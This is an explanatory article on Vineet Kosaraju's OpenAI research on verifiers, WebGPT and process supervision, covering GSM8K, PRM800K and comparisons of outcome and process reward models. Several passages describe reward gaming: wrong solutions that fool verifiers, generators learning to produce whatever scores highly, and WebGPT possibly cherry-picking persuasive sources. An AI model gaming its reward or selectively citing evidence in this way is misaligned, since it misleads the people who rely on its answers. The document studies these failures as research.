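# Vineet Kosaraju's work at OpenAI on verifiers and process supervision

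## Who Vineet Kosaraju is and what his papers are about

Vineet Kosaraju is a machine-learning researcher who has published from OpenAI since January 2021. Three of the five papers he has co-written there are about training a model to tell good reasoning from bad. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained one language model to judge another's answers to school arithmetic problems. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) did something similar for answers that a model had researched on the web, using human preferences as the standard. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) found that such a judge was more reliable when trained on marks for each step of a solution than on marks for the final answer. They argued that marking the steps is also safer.

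The question arose because language models make mistakes. They write text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and the models of 2021 couldn't go back and correct an error, so a solution that went wrong early seldom recovered. A judge that detects these errors can be used to reject bad solutions, and its scores can be used to train a better model. Lightman and colleagues point out that in both cases the whole system is only as reliable as the judge.

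### The basic ideas on one small problem

One of the problems that Cobbe and colleagues released with their paper is roughly this: Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people. How many does each person eat? Suppose the *generator*, the language model that writes candidate solutions, writes the three below. The first follows the worked answer in the dataset, and the other two are invented for illustration.

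| Candidate solution | Final answer | Mark on the outcome | Marks on the steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 2 = 8 dozen; 8 × 12 = 96 cookies; 96 ÷ 16 = 6 | 6 | Correct | All three steps right |
| 4 × 2 = 8 dozen; 8 × 10 = 80 cookies; 80 ÷ 16 = 5 | 5 | Incorrect | Step one right, step two wrong |
| 4 + 2 = 6, so each person eats 6 | 6 | Correct | Step one wrong |

Each candidate contains a *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before its final answer. One of the smaller models that Cobbe and colleagues tested solved 20.6% of problems when it wrote out its reasoning and 5.2% when it didn't. Hunter Lightman, the first author of the 2023 paper, gave two possible reasons for this in a talk that summer, *Improving Mathematical Reasoning with Process Supervision* (Lightman, 2023). The extra text may let the model spend more computation on the problem. It may also steer the model towards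 the part of its training data where people reason carefully, such as mathematics blogs, and away from places where people blurt out answers.

A *reward model* is a model trained to score another model's output. What the score means depends on the training data. Cobbe and colleagues trained theirs, which they called a *verifier*, on solutions labeled "correct" or "incorrect", so its score estimates the probability that a solution is correct. For WebGPT, people compared pairs of answers and picked the better one, so the reward model's score predicts human preference, and a high score doesn't necessarily mean that the answer is true.

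The simplest way to use a reward model is *best-of-N selection*, which the papers also call rejection sampling. It samples N answers, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. If a reward model gave the three cookie solutions 0.9, 0.1 and 0.4, best-of-3 selection would return the one that counts 96 cookies. This method doesn't change the generator, but it takes more computation because the generator has to write N solutions for every one that the user sees. *Majority voting*, a common baseline, needs no reward model. It picks the most frequent final answer, which here would be 6, given by two of the three solutions, although the reasoning in one of those two is nonsense.

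*Reinforcement learning* changes the generator itself. The model produces an output and receives a numerical reward, and training makes high-reward outputs more likely. The reward can come from a reward model or a check against an answer key. This is the more powerful use of a judge but also the riskier one, because the generator gets better at producing whatever scores well, including bad outputs that the judge mistakenly scores highly.

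One source of marks is *outcome supervision*, which is feedback based only on the final result. Where an answer key exists, a program can compare the answers, so nobody has to read the working. But outcome supervision gives full marks to the solution that adds 4 and 2, which is a *false positive* because it reaches the right answer through wrong reasoning. It also marks the solution that counts 80 cookies only as "incorrect", although the first step is correct and its error is in one identifiable place, where it treats a dozen as ten.

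*Process supervision* is feedback on each step of the reasoning. It catches the false positive and locates the error in the 80-cookie solution, but somebody has to read the steps. Lightman and colleagues collected about 800,000 human labels on steps of model-written mathematics solutions and published them as PRM800K. A reward model that learns from outcomes is an *outcome reward model* (ORM), and one that learns from steps is a *process reward model* (PRM), which scores every step. The verifiers of 2021 were ORMs, and Lightman called them that in his talk, though the 2021 paper does not use the term when describing its method.

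In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, outcome supervision and process supervision are two ways of training the judge. Lightman and colleagues kept the generator fixed and deliberately did not train it with reinforcement learning. Other writers use the same terms for the rewards a generator receives during reinforcement learning, and results from one setting do not automatically carry over to the other. For example, a judge trained on false positives picks some bad solutions, while a generator rewarded for false positives learns to write more of them.

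### From pedestrians' paths to reasoning models

Kosaraju wrote his earliest papers at Stanford University, on computer vision. *Social-BiGAT* (Kosaraju, Sadeghian and colleagues, 2019) is a method for predicting where people in a crowd will walk next, which matters for self-driving cars and for robots that move among people. Kosaraju is the first author, sharing equal credit with Amir Sadeghian, and the paper appeared at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Prediction is difficult because pedestrians react to one another and to obstacles, and each could reasonably go several ways. Earlier methods had mostly ignored this range of possible paths. *Social-BiGAT* handles it with a generative adversarial network, a pair of networks in which one produces candidate paths and the other is trained to tell them from real ones.

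His page on dblp, a public bibliography of computer science, lists three more papers from before his OpenAI work. One is also about pedestrians' paths, one is about 3D point clouds, and one, from 2020, applies the language model BERT to chemistry. None appears from its title to be about judging a model's reasoning.

In the first OpenAI paper, *Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation*, Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues (2021) wanted a single program that could control a robot to rearrange objects on a table into any layout a person might request. Writing thousands of practice tasks by hand would have been slow, so they had two programs, Alice and Bob, generate them. Alice moves the objects for a fixed number of steps, and their final layout becomes Bob's goal. Bob starts from the same initial layout and tries to reach that goal. Alice earns 5 points when Bob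 fails, plus 1 for any valid goal, and loses 3 for putting objects outside the permitted area. Bob earns 1 point for each object placed correctly and 5 more for completing the layout.

Every goal is achievable because Alice has just achieved it, so when Bob fails, he can learn by imitating what she did. As Bob improves, Alice has to find harder goals, and the difficulty rises without anyone designing a curriculum. The resulting program could stack blocks, set a table and solve simple puzzles without having trained on those tasks, although all of this happened in simulation. The paper lists its fifteen authors in random order, so Kosaraju's position doesn't indicate how much he contributed.

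In the robotics work, a program computes Bob's reward by measuring how far each object is from its target and how far it has turned. The work that came next dealt with written reasoning, which nobody can measure that way. Arithmetic problems have an answer key, but it covers only the final answer, and most questions people care about have no key. A reward model is a learned substitute for the missing measurement, and it can be wrong.

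The verifier paper followed in October 2021. A footnote marks Karl Cobbe and Kosaraju, two of its twelve authors, as equal contributors and gives their addresses for correspondence. This is Kosaraju's strongest credit on the three papers about judging answers. He, Cobbe and John Schulman also signed OpenAI's post presenting the work to a general audience.

Kosaraju had a smaller part in WebGPT, from December 2021, and the paper describes his role more precisely. It credits Reiichiro Nakano, Jacob Hilton, Suchir Balaji and Schulman with leading the project, running the data collection and experiments, and writing the paper. Kosaraju is listed as one of four other people who "made key contributions to the project codebase". WebGPT was therefore not his project, and he is not credited with writing its discussion of truthfulness and the risks of web access.

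*Let's Verify Step by Step* came out in May 2023 and appeared in 2024 at ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference. Four of its ten authors are starred as "primary authors": Lightman, Kosaraju, Yura Burda and Cobbe. The star does not show how the four divided the work, and only Cobbe is listed for correspondence. Cobbe, Kosaraju and Schulman are the only people on all three papers, and only Cobbe and Kosaraju have a star on both of the mathematics papers. Lightman said in his July 2023 talk that he had been at OpenAI for about a year and a half, so he arrived after the verifier paper. Kosaraju was a main author both before and after the move from answers to steps, whoever had the idea for it.

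In 2024 OpenAI released o1, a *reasoning model*, meaning one that works through a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI's credits for o1 list 21 "foundational contributors" to the reasoning research, alphabetically by first name. They include Kosaraju, Cobbe and Lightman, three of the 2023 paper's four primary authors. The credits don't show whether o1 grew out of process supervision, because they don't describe what each person did or how OpenAI trained the model.

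The latest entry on his dblp page is "Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models", from February 2025. It has 23 named authors, again in alphabetical order, so the list shows that he took part but not how much he contributed.

### His views and the team's

There is no known essay, talk or interview in which Kosaraju gives his own views on the risks of AI. Lightman gave the talk on the 2023 paper for OpenAI's online forum, and Kosaraju appears only in the list of authors. In the talk, Lightman mentioned a team called MathGen and a wider group of collaborators, but did not say whether Kosaraju belonged to either.

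The nearest thing to a personal statement from Kosaraju is the 2021 post he signed with two others. They call "producing correct arguments and recognizing incorrect ones" key challenges in developing more general AI. They justify the work in terms of ability, pointing out that grade-school children could reason through several steps of arithmetic more dependably than the best language models could. They don't mention alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend.

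"Let's Verify Step by Step" (2023), which has ten authors, also makes a safety argument for process supervision. Lightman and colleagues argue that it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse, while outcome supervision rewards a result without checking the reasoning behind it. They also report a negative *alignment tax*, the performance lost by making a model safer, because the method they consider safer performed better in their experiments. Kosaraju is a primary author, so it is fair to suppose that he found the argument at least reasonable, but nobody outside the team can tell whether he wrote any of it or how much weight he gives it.

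In the o1 credits, OpenAI separately lists the people who worked on the model's safety, and Kosaraju is not among them. Being on the research list did not rule this out, since several people, including Boaz Barak and Eric Wallace, appear on both. His absence from the safety list is decent evidence about his job on o1, which was research on reasoning, but very weak evidence about what he thinks.

The most recent dated evidence that Kosaraju worked at OpenAI is the February 2025 paper. His dblp page listed nothing newer in November 2025, but that is weak evidence that he has left, because his previous paper came out almost two years before the February one.

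## Experiments with judges of whole answers: GSM8K and WebGPT

The OpenAI team needed thousands of problems with known answers to train a judge of arithmetic solutions. Some of the collections available in 2021 were small or repetitive, and others had many errors. MATH, a newer set of competition problems, was so hard for the models of the day that improvements would barely have changed their scores. Cobbe and colleagues therefore commissioned GSM8K, a collection of 8,500 grade-school word problems.

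Contractors wrote the problems, sometimes starting from suggestions generated by GPT-3, the OpenAI language model on which every model in the experiments was also based. Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve all of them. Other contractors then solved every problem again, and the team repaired or discarded any problem whose answers disagreed. In a second check of a smaller sample, answers still disagreed on 1.7% of problems, which the team took as the share that were broken or ambiguous. About 7,500 problems are for training. The team rounded the number of test problems to 1,000, but *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026) gives the exact figure as 1,319.

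The problem about Beth's cookies is typical. Its solution has one sentence for each of the three steps, and the final answer is on its own line so that a program can find it. The calculations include markup that the models learned to copy. Whenever a model wrote an expression in this markup at test time, a calculator filled in the result, because even the largest model often got plain arithmetic wrong. The scores therefore depend mostly on whether a model chose the right operations.

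### How the verifier learned from final answers

The baseline was finetuning, which here means further training on the GSM8K problems and their written solutions. The finetuned model then got one attempt at each test problem. Training a verifier took three stages:

1. Finetune a generator for two epochs, or passes through the training problems.
2. Sample 100 solutions to each training problem, and let a program label each one correct or incorrect by its final answer. This gives about 750,000 labeled solutions.
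3. Train the verifier, which starts as a copy of the generator, to predict those labels.

At test time, the system used best-of-100 selection on each new problem.

The generator was trained for only two epochs because a judge can only choose among the answers the generator produces. With more training, the generator's single best guess kept improving, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 100 guesses fell because it had become overconfident and its guesses were too similar.

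The verifier scored a solution after every token. Training reduced the squared error (*v*ₜ − *c*)² at each token, where *v*ₜ is the score after token *t*, and *c* is 1 if the solution's final answer is right and 0 otherwise. The ideal score after token *t* is therefore the probability that a solution that starts with the same *t* tokens will end in the right answer.

Every token in a solution has the same target, so the verifier gets no separate feedback on each step. In the solution that wrongly counts 80 cookies, the correct first step gets a target of 0, as does the mistake that follows. The verifier can learn that the first step is fine only because other solutions that begin the same way reach the correct answer, 6, so it needs many examples to learn which step was wrong.

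A verifier that gave one score per solution learned faster at first than one that scored every token, but it soon overfitted, doing well on its training examples at the expense of new ones. The token-by-token verifier eventually performed better. Cobbe and colleagues suspected that scoring every token pushes a model to judge the reasoning throughout and not just memorize answers. But the single-score verifier nearly matched it once they added dropout, a standard way to reduce overfitting by randomly switching off parts of a network during training. Much of the token-by-token verifier's advantage may therefore have been protection against overfitting.

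### What the verifier gained, and where the gains stopped

A generator with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), paired with a verifier of the same size, slightly outperformed a finetuned model with 175 billion. Adding the verifier thus improved performance about as much as a 30-fold increase in model size. This comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage because it ignores the computation needed to answer each problem. Generating a hundred solutions with the small model takes more than three times as much computation as generating one with the large model, even before the verifier scores them.

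According to OpenAI's post about the work, the system scored 55% on a set of problems, nearly twice the accuracy of a finetuned GPT-3. A small sample of 9- to 12-year-olds scored 60% on the same problems.

Verifiers trained on only a small part of the training set did not help. The team attributed this to verifiers memorizing the final answers to the few problems they saw before learning anything general about good reasoning. Larger verifiers needed fewer problems to outperform finetuning.

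The method also depends on written working. The 6-billion-parameter generator's score fell from 20.6% to 5.2% when it skipped its working. Both scores were measured without a verifier, but a verifier could hardly have made up the difference, since a bare number gives it very little to judge.

It is less clear how carefully the verifiers check the working. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, and verifiers far smaller than their generators still helped a lot. Cobbe and colleagues inferred that the verifier may often rely on fairly coarse signs of a bad solution instead of checking it thoroughly. But *TinyGSM* (Liu, Bubeck and colleagues, 2023) found with much smaller models that enlarging the verifier from 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters added 7.2 percentage points to accuracy, while enlarging the generator by the same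 amount added 5.1.

The most important limit was that, for the 6-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose only until the team sampled about 400 solutions per problem, and then began to fall. The team attributed the drop to "adversarial" solutions, which are wrong but fool the verifier.

An invented example shows why drawing more samples can make results worse. Suppose that one solution in 1,000 is wrong but gets a higher score than any correct one. The chance of drawing at least one such solution is about 10% with 100 samples, 33% with 400 and 96% with 3,200. Meanwhile, the generator will have found a correct solution early on for most of the problems it can solve at all, so extra samples bring fewer and fewer new successes while the chance that the judge picks a wrong solution over a correct one keeps growing.

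The system did better when it took a majority vote among the highest-scoring solutions instead of returning the top one. The best number of solutions to include in the vote was three to five out of 100 samples, and about 30 out of 3,200. Voting probably helps because one mistakenly high score can no longer decide the answer, but it doesn't correct errors that many high-scoring solutions share.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

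Even an ideal verifier of this kind would learn to predict the wrong thing, because its training data includes every false positive as an example of a correct solution, and adding more labels of the same kind doesn't fix this.

Cobbe and colleagues acknowledged the problem but didn't measure how common it was. *PROCESSBENCH* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has the best figures. People with doctoral-level mathematics checked solutions written by twelve open models. Among solutions with the right final answer, they found a faulty step in 3.5% for GSM8K, 18.8% for MATH and 51.8% for Omni-MATH, an Olympiad-level set. The GSM8K figure rests on only seven faulty solutions out of 200, and the models were much newer than those of 2021, but the share of faulty solutions still rises steeply with difficulty. Labels based on answers are a decent substitute for labels based on reasoning in grade-school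 arithmetic, but a poor one on the hardest problems, where people most need help with checking.

Best-of-N selection doesn't remove false positives either. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, applied it to competition problems and had people read the selected solutions. Accuracy generally rose with the number of samples, whether they counted all right answers or only those with sound reasoning, but the gap between the two persisted. They didn't test models that write very long chains of thought, so the result may not apply to today's reasoning models.

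A verifier can still be better than its labels. Cobbe and colleagues show one solution that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning and received a low score from the verifier. That score is a mistake according to the answer key, but anyone who reads the solution would agree with it. Bad reasoning usually leads to wrong answers, so a verifier trained on final answers can learn to give bad reasoning lower scores in general. But the team chose this example by hand, and it doesn't show how often this happens.

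### What became of GSM8K

The team also estimated how large a model would need to be to solve 80% of the test problems with finetuning alone, without a verifier. If accuracy kept rising by the same amount with every tenfold increase in size, the model would need 10¹⁶ parameters, about 57,000 times as many as the largest GPT-3. They called the extrapolation naive, and it assumed that the training set stayed the same.

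Models trained on better data surpassed it within about two years. Liu and colleagues list a 70-billion-parameter model, finetuned on an expanded set of problems, that scored 82.3% with one attempt per problem and no verifier. For their own system, they had GPT-3.5 write 12.3 million practice problems with solutions in Python code. Finetuning on these raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score from 44.6% to 68.2%. A verifier of the same size, choosing among 48 attempts, then raised the score to 81.5%, above GPT-3.5's 77.4%.

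The 2021 team had been more accurate about data. They thought the 175-billion-parameter model would need at least 100 times as many training problems to reach 80%, and Liu and colleagues used over 1,600 times as many. Their result shows that the verifier remained useful after the generator had improved a great deal, but not that size was irrelevant, since a much larger model wrote the small system's training problems.

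In July 2023, Lightman said that GPT-4 solved about 92% of GSM8K and that his group considered the benchmark "sort of solved". A judge can now add almost nothing to the results. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) sampled eight answers per GSM8K problem from a 7-billion-parameter model. A majority vote was right 96.7% of the time, compared with 96.8% to 97.0% for selection by various trained judges. A perfect judge would have reached 98.1%.

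When scores are near the top of the scale, faults in the test itself matter. For *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) took a sample of 300 questions and inspected each one that at least one of several leading models got wrong. They list 26 as badly written and one as having the wrong answer, which is 9% of the sample, although elsewhere they put the share at 5%. In one of the bad questions, a farmer has ten stalls in the first sentence and twenty in the next. Such faults caused about half of the errors that models made on the original sample. *KisMATH* (2025) reports fewer, with 20 faulty problems in 1,000, which is close to the original estimate. Both methods use disagreement by models to find suspect questions, so both can miss faults that don't affect the models' answers.

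Contamination is a bigger problem for anyone who uses GSM8K today. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models (models not yet trained to be assistants) by giving them a few solved examples and a test question, then letting them keep writing past the answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base went on to write out other test questions with their solutions, reproducing 80.1% of the GSM8K test set. The other three reproduced between 0.8% and 5.1%. Marking every leaked problem wrong lowered ERNIE's score from 91.2% to 17.2%. The 17.2% is a lower bound, since the model could probably solve many of the leaked problems anyway, but the 91.2% isn't a reliable measure of its ability.

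*Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) offers less direct evidence. A statistical test for memorization flagged 21% to 78% of GSM8K samples in four small open models, but none in a version of the problems with redefined arithmetic operators.

None of this undermines the 2021 comparison, because the problems were new then and any faulty ones counted against both finetuning and verification. But a high GSM8K score is now weak evidence of how well a model reasons.

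### WebGPT: judging answers that have no key

Kosaraju worked on the code for WebGPT, an attempt to train a judge for questions without an answer key. Most of the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations of any topic.

Nakano and colleagues built a text-only web browser. At each step, GPT-3 received the question, a summary of its past actions and the text of the current page, and had to reply with a command. The commands let it search with Bing, follow a link, scroll, find a phrase or quote a passage. The browser saved each quotation with the title and domain of its page. After browsing, the model wrote an answer from the question and its saved quotations, which served as references. The team blocked Reddit and Quora so that the model couldn't copy an existing answer.

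GPT-3 had never seen these commands, so it first learned to use them by imitating contractors, who answered about 6,000 questions with the same browser. Contractors also compared about 21,500 pairs of answers, mostly written by models, and about 16,000 of these comparisons were used to train the final reward models. If two answers score *r*₁ and *r*₂, the reward model estimates the probability that people prefer the first as 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)). If the first answer scores one point higher, this probability is about 73%.

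These labels are much less certain than an answer key. A comparison took about ten minutes, and two contractors agreed only 73% of the time. Five people supplied about half of the data, so the model largely learned the preferences of a few well-educated contractors following detailed instructions.

The best system had 175 billion parameters and used best-of-64 selection, so it researched and answered each question 64 times. The results below count a tie as half a win.

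| Comparison | Share won by the first |
|---|---|
| Best-of-64 against the human demonstrators | 56% |
| Best-of-64 against the top-voted Reddit answers | 69% |
| Best-of-64 against the model trained only by imitation | 68% |
| Reinforcement learning against the model trained only by imitation | 58% |

The result against the demonstrators is the most informative, although its margin is the smallest. Both sides gave references and wrote in a similar style, and a model that only imitates people shouldn't be expected to beat them, so the judge probably explains the win. For the Reddit comparison, the team removed the references and hired new contractors with much shorter instructions. This was closer to how ordinary readers would judge, but it made factual accuracy harder to check, and the two sides still differed in style.

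Best-of-64 selection did better than reinforcement learning with the same reward model, and combining the two brought little further benefit. Nakano and colleagues offer several possible reasons. Sixty-four attempts use more computation and let the system visit many more websites before choosing an answer. The reward model was also trained mainly on answers from imitation-trained models and best-of-N selection, so it may have been more likely to overrate the unfamiliar answers that reinforcement learning produces. To limit this, they had penalized the reinforcement-learning model for drifting too far from the imitation-trained one. The comparison doesn't show that selection is always better, because selection used far more computation per answer.

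### Why references help, and how they can mislead

The references were meant to help the contractors as much as the reader. Checking an arbitrary claim can take expertise and hours of research, and two careful people may still disagree. Checking whether a quoted passage supports the claim is much easier. The team therefore told contractors to judge whether each claim was common knowledge or supported by a reliable source, and not to research the facts themselves.

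This makes the task manageable but changes what the reward model learns, since a claim can have support and still be false. The team tested the system on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Its answers were true 75% of the time, and both true and informative 54% of the time. This was better than GPT-3 without a browser but worse than people. When asked whether someone who dreams of doing something and makes a wish will succeed, WebGPT answered that the power of thought can make a wish come true. It had found an unreliable source that supported the claim. Citations can make such an answer more harmful because they make it seem authoritative.

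Nakano and colleagues warned that the problem could grow. Their training rewards a model for references that contractors find convincing, whether or not these fairly represent the evidence. In its post on WebGPT, OpenAI predicted that a sufficiently capable model would "cherry-pick" persuasive sources. The team saw early signs of this in WebGPT's tendency to accept whatever a question assumed, though they didn't measure how often its choice of sources was one-sided. They proposed debate as one remedy, with models looking for evidence both for and against a claim.

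In both experiments, a judge improved the answers without anyone grading the reasoning behind them. The GSM8K solutions showed their working, but the labels didn't depend on it. In WebGPT, the browser recorded every search and page, but the contractors compared only the finished answers and their references. A model that passed over three pages of contrary evidence before quoting a favorable one would have earned the same score as a model that found no contrary evidence.

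WebGPT's contractors did give some finer feedback, as they could mark how well the sources supported each claim in an answer and rate the answers separately for things like coherence. The team trained the final reward model only on the overall verdict. They had also tried training it to predict some of the finer ratings, but this didn't significantly improve its accuracy. That is only weak evidence against detailed feedback, because they still measured accuracy by how well the model predicted which answer people preferred overall.

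## The controlled comparison: feedback on steps against feedback on answers

DeepMind ran the first thorough test of whether feedback on the reasoning produces a better reward model, and the two kinds of model performed almost equally well on final answers. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained both kinds on GSM8K with a 70-billion-parameter model. Each reward model predicted "correct" or "incorrect" after every step. The ORM was trained on whether the final answer was right, and the PRM on human labels marking the first major mistake in each solution. To choose among 96 solutions, the system added up the scores of all solutions that shared a final answer and picked the answer with the highest total.

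The final answer was wrong 14.8% of the time with the ORM and 14.1% with the PRM. People then checked the reasoning behind some of the right answers and found a faulty step in 4.4% of the ORM's choices and 3.5% of the PRM's, but they disagreed with each other so often that this difference means little.

The ORM had learned to score steps much as the PRM did. Its step scores agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the answer-based labels it had trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspected that recognizing a sound step is easier for a model than computing the final answer internally. They warned that this might hold only for simple mathematics, where wrong reasoning seldom leads to a right answer.

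The kind of feedback mattered more when it went to the generator. A generator rewarded only for right final answers got about as many final answers wrong as one that imitated people's worked solutions (23.5% against 22.3%, with majority voting and no judge). But 19.8% of its right answers had a faulty step in the working, compared with 11.4% for the generator that imitated people's solutions.

The PRM was also trained on far less data than the ORM. It had human labels on 1,560 solutions, so few that it had to start as a copy of the ORM. The ORM was trained on 96 solutions to each of about 7,100 problems.

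### How the step judge worked

Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with a stronger model, almost fifty times as many human-labeled solutions, and the much harder problems in the MATH dataset. The best score on MATH was 6.9% when the dataset came out, and they gave 50.3% as the best before GPT-4.

The generator was the base version of GPT-4, with extra training on mathematical text. The team finetuned it on some of its own correct solutions, only so that it would write one step per line. They did not train it further, and every large judge chose from the same pool of solutions.

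People read these solutions line by line. They marked a step positive if it was correct and made progress, neutral if it was acceptable but made no progress or was slightly misleading, and negative if it was wrong or unreasonable. They knew the right final answer but didn't see a model solution. Seeing one might have biased them towards one route.

Labelers stopped at the first step they rated negative. As a result, step labels give the same information as an outcome label when a solution is correct, that every step is right, and add only the location of the first mistake when it is not. Labelers also did not have to decide whether a step that follows correctly from a wrong number is itself correct.

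The PRM learned to predict these labels. For each step *k* of a new solution it gives a probability *p*ₖ that the step is acceptable, counting neutral as positive, and the solution's score is the product

score = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₖ, taken over all the steps,

which stands for the probability that the whole solution is free of mistakes. Three steps at 0.95, 0.90 and 0.98 give 0.84. If the middle step gets 0.20 instead of 0.90, the score falls to 0.19, so one bad step is enough to sink a solution.

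Multiplying the step scores also penalizes longer solutions. Ten steps at 0.95 each give a score of 0.60, and twenty give 0.36. Using the lowest step score instead would avoid this, but the choice made little difference in practice. Four scoring rules, which differed in how they combined step scores and counted neutral steps, gave results between 77.4% and 78.2%.

### The large-scale result

The main test used 500 MATH problems that the team had kept out of training, with up to 1,860 solutions to each. A second test used questions from recent Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American high-school students take for college credit, and from recent AMC mathematics competitions. In this test, the judges chose among 100 solutions to each question.

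| Test | PRM | ORM | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 500 problems | 78.2% | 72.4% | 69.6% |
| All exam questions, 234 | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |
| AP Calculus, 45 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry, 60 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics, 45 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12, 84 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |

On MATH, the PRM picked correct answers to 29 more problems than the ORM did, and Lightman and colleagues found that this lead widened as the number of solutions grew. With too many solutions to choose from, the 2021 verifier had started to pick worse answers. The new ORM's choices also got slightly worse on the easiest fifth of the problems, but the PRM's didn't.

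The step judge's advantage carried over to exam problems written after the team had assembled GPT-4's pretraining data. The ORM did worse than a majority vote on all three AP subjects and came out ahead overall only because of the AMC questions.

However, these results can't isolate the effect of step labels, because the PRM and ORM were trained on different solutions. The PRM's training set consisted mostly of wrong solutions that an earlier PRM had rated highly. The ORM's was about ten times as large and consisted of 100 randomly sampled solutions per problem. Training the ORM on the PRM's solutions would have put it at a disadvantage, since so few of them reached the right answer. The team tried adding them to a random sample, but the ORM didn't improve. Repeating the whole exercise wasn't practical either because, as Lightman put it, they "only got one go" at it with GPT-4.

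### Using the large judge to label for small ones

The team's solution was to let the large PRM do the labeling. They sampled between 1 and 200 solutions per problem from a much smaller generator, whose pretraining had taken about 200 times less computation than GPT-4's, and trained three series of small judges on the same solutions:

- a PRM that learned from the large PRM's verdict on each step, up to the first mistake;
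- an ORM that learned from the large PRM's verdict on the whole solution, which counted as correct only if every step passed;
- an ORM that learned from the final answer alone.

The small PRM did best at every training set size. The ORM trained on the large PRM's overall verdict came second, clearly ahead of the ORM trained on final answers.

This comparison splits the advantage of step labels into two parts. The gap between the two ORMs reflects false positives, which the large PRM can reject but an answer key can't. The remaining gap arises because step labels identify where the mistake is. Lightman thought an ORM might close that gap with a lot more data.

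This is the best evidence in the paper that step labels themselves help, because nothing else differed between the judges. One weakness is that the labels came from a model, whose judgments may be more consistent than people's and so easier for another model to learn. The experiment also compares the methods by number of solutions and ignores the cost of labeling them. Outcome labels are nearly free when there is an answer key. Lightman and colleagues reply that harder fields will have no key, so deciding whether a solution is correct will mean looking for its first mistake anyway.

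The team explains the result in terms of *credit assignment*, the problem of working out which part of a solution is wrong. An ORM has to do this without help. This is more difficult for hard problems, because most solutions to them contain an error somewhere, so another "incorrect" label provides very little information.

"Let's Verify Step by Step" also suggests that the amount of data explains why Uesato and colleagues found little difference between the two methods. In the small-scale experiment, a little process supervision did about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, and the PRM did better when both had plenty of data. The earlier study had only 1,560 labeled solutions, which fits this explanation. The difficulty of the problems may have mattered too, since step labels help less when an ORM can already recognize sound steps, as it could on GSM8K.

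### Choosing which solutions to label

Human labels were expensive, so the team tried not to use them on obvious errors. They showed people mainly solutions that reached a wrong answer but got high scores from the current PRM, which must have misjudged at least one step in each. Choosing examples this way, instead of at random, is a form of *active learning*.

To measure the benefit of choosing which solutions to label, the researchers trained a small selector model on one solution per problem and used it to score 1,000 more for each problem. They then chose a training set in which 80% of the solutions were the most convincing wrong ones and the rest were the most convincing of those remaining, right or wrong. Judging by the slopes of the two trend lines, each label on these solutions was as useful as about 2.6 labels on randomly chosen ones. The largest training set fell a little below the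 trend, perhaps because it took a fifth of the pool and so included less convincing or less varied solutions.

In small-scale experiments, the team tried repeatedly retraining the selector as labels came in. Training became unstable for reasons they couldn't diagnose, and the resulting reward models were no better. They had also retrained the large PRM throughout the human data collection, which may have helped, but they had no evidence that it did.

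The whole study has some other limits. GPT-4's training data may have included MATH problems, although the team tried to filter them out of the extra mathematical text. This would probably raise every method's score by a similar amount, and the exam results make it less worrying. The study tested only problems with definite final answers, including those in chemistry and physics. The team never trained the generator against either judge, so the study can't show what happens when a model learns to get high scores from one.

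### PRM800K and the 500 problems left over

The raw dataset has 1,085,590 step labels on 101,599 solutions. About 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions remained after the team removed quality-control questions and steps that people could not judge.

Data collection had two phases. In the first, people rated several alternative versions of each step and could write their own if all were bad. This was slow and repetitive, and it produced only about 5% of the data. In the second, they read complete solutions and stopped at the first error. This phase had ten rounds, and a retrained PRM selected the solutions for each.

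Only 13.2% of the solutions from the second phase were correct, compared with 85.1% from the first. The steps are better balanced. About 73% of all step labels mark a correct step, because even a wrong solution usually starts with correct steps.

Before joining the second phase, each person labeled 30 test questions and had to agree with the researchers on at least 75%. The team also mixed test questions into every round and dropped people whose work declined too much. The labels therefore met a fairly modest standard.

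The team had started to collect several solutions per training problem and worried about overfitting, so they moved 4,500 of MATH's 5,000 test problems into the training set and kept a random 500 for testing. Other researchers adopted these 500 as a benchmark. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, already called the subset "MATH500" and found that it gave results similar to the full test set's.

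The unusual split can mislead anyone who reuses the labels, because PRM800K includes most of the problems in the official MATH test. Before training a judge on PRM800K, Zheng and colleagues removed every problem that also appeared in their own benchmark. MATH has also become much easier for models. Zhang and colleagues found that a majority vote over only eight answers from a 7-billion-parameter model was right on 87.1% of MATH problems, which leaves a judge far less room to improve on the result than GPT-4's 69.6% did.

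### Labels without people

Wang, Li and colleagues replaced the human readers with a simple test. To label a step, they have a model continue the solution from that point eight times and a program check the final answers. A "hard" label marks the step as good if any continuation reaches the right answer, while a "soft" label is the share of continuations that do. If six of eight continuations from "8 dozen" reach the right answer, 6 cookies each, the step gets a hard label of 1 and a soft label of 0.75.

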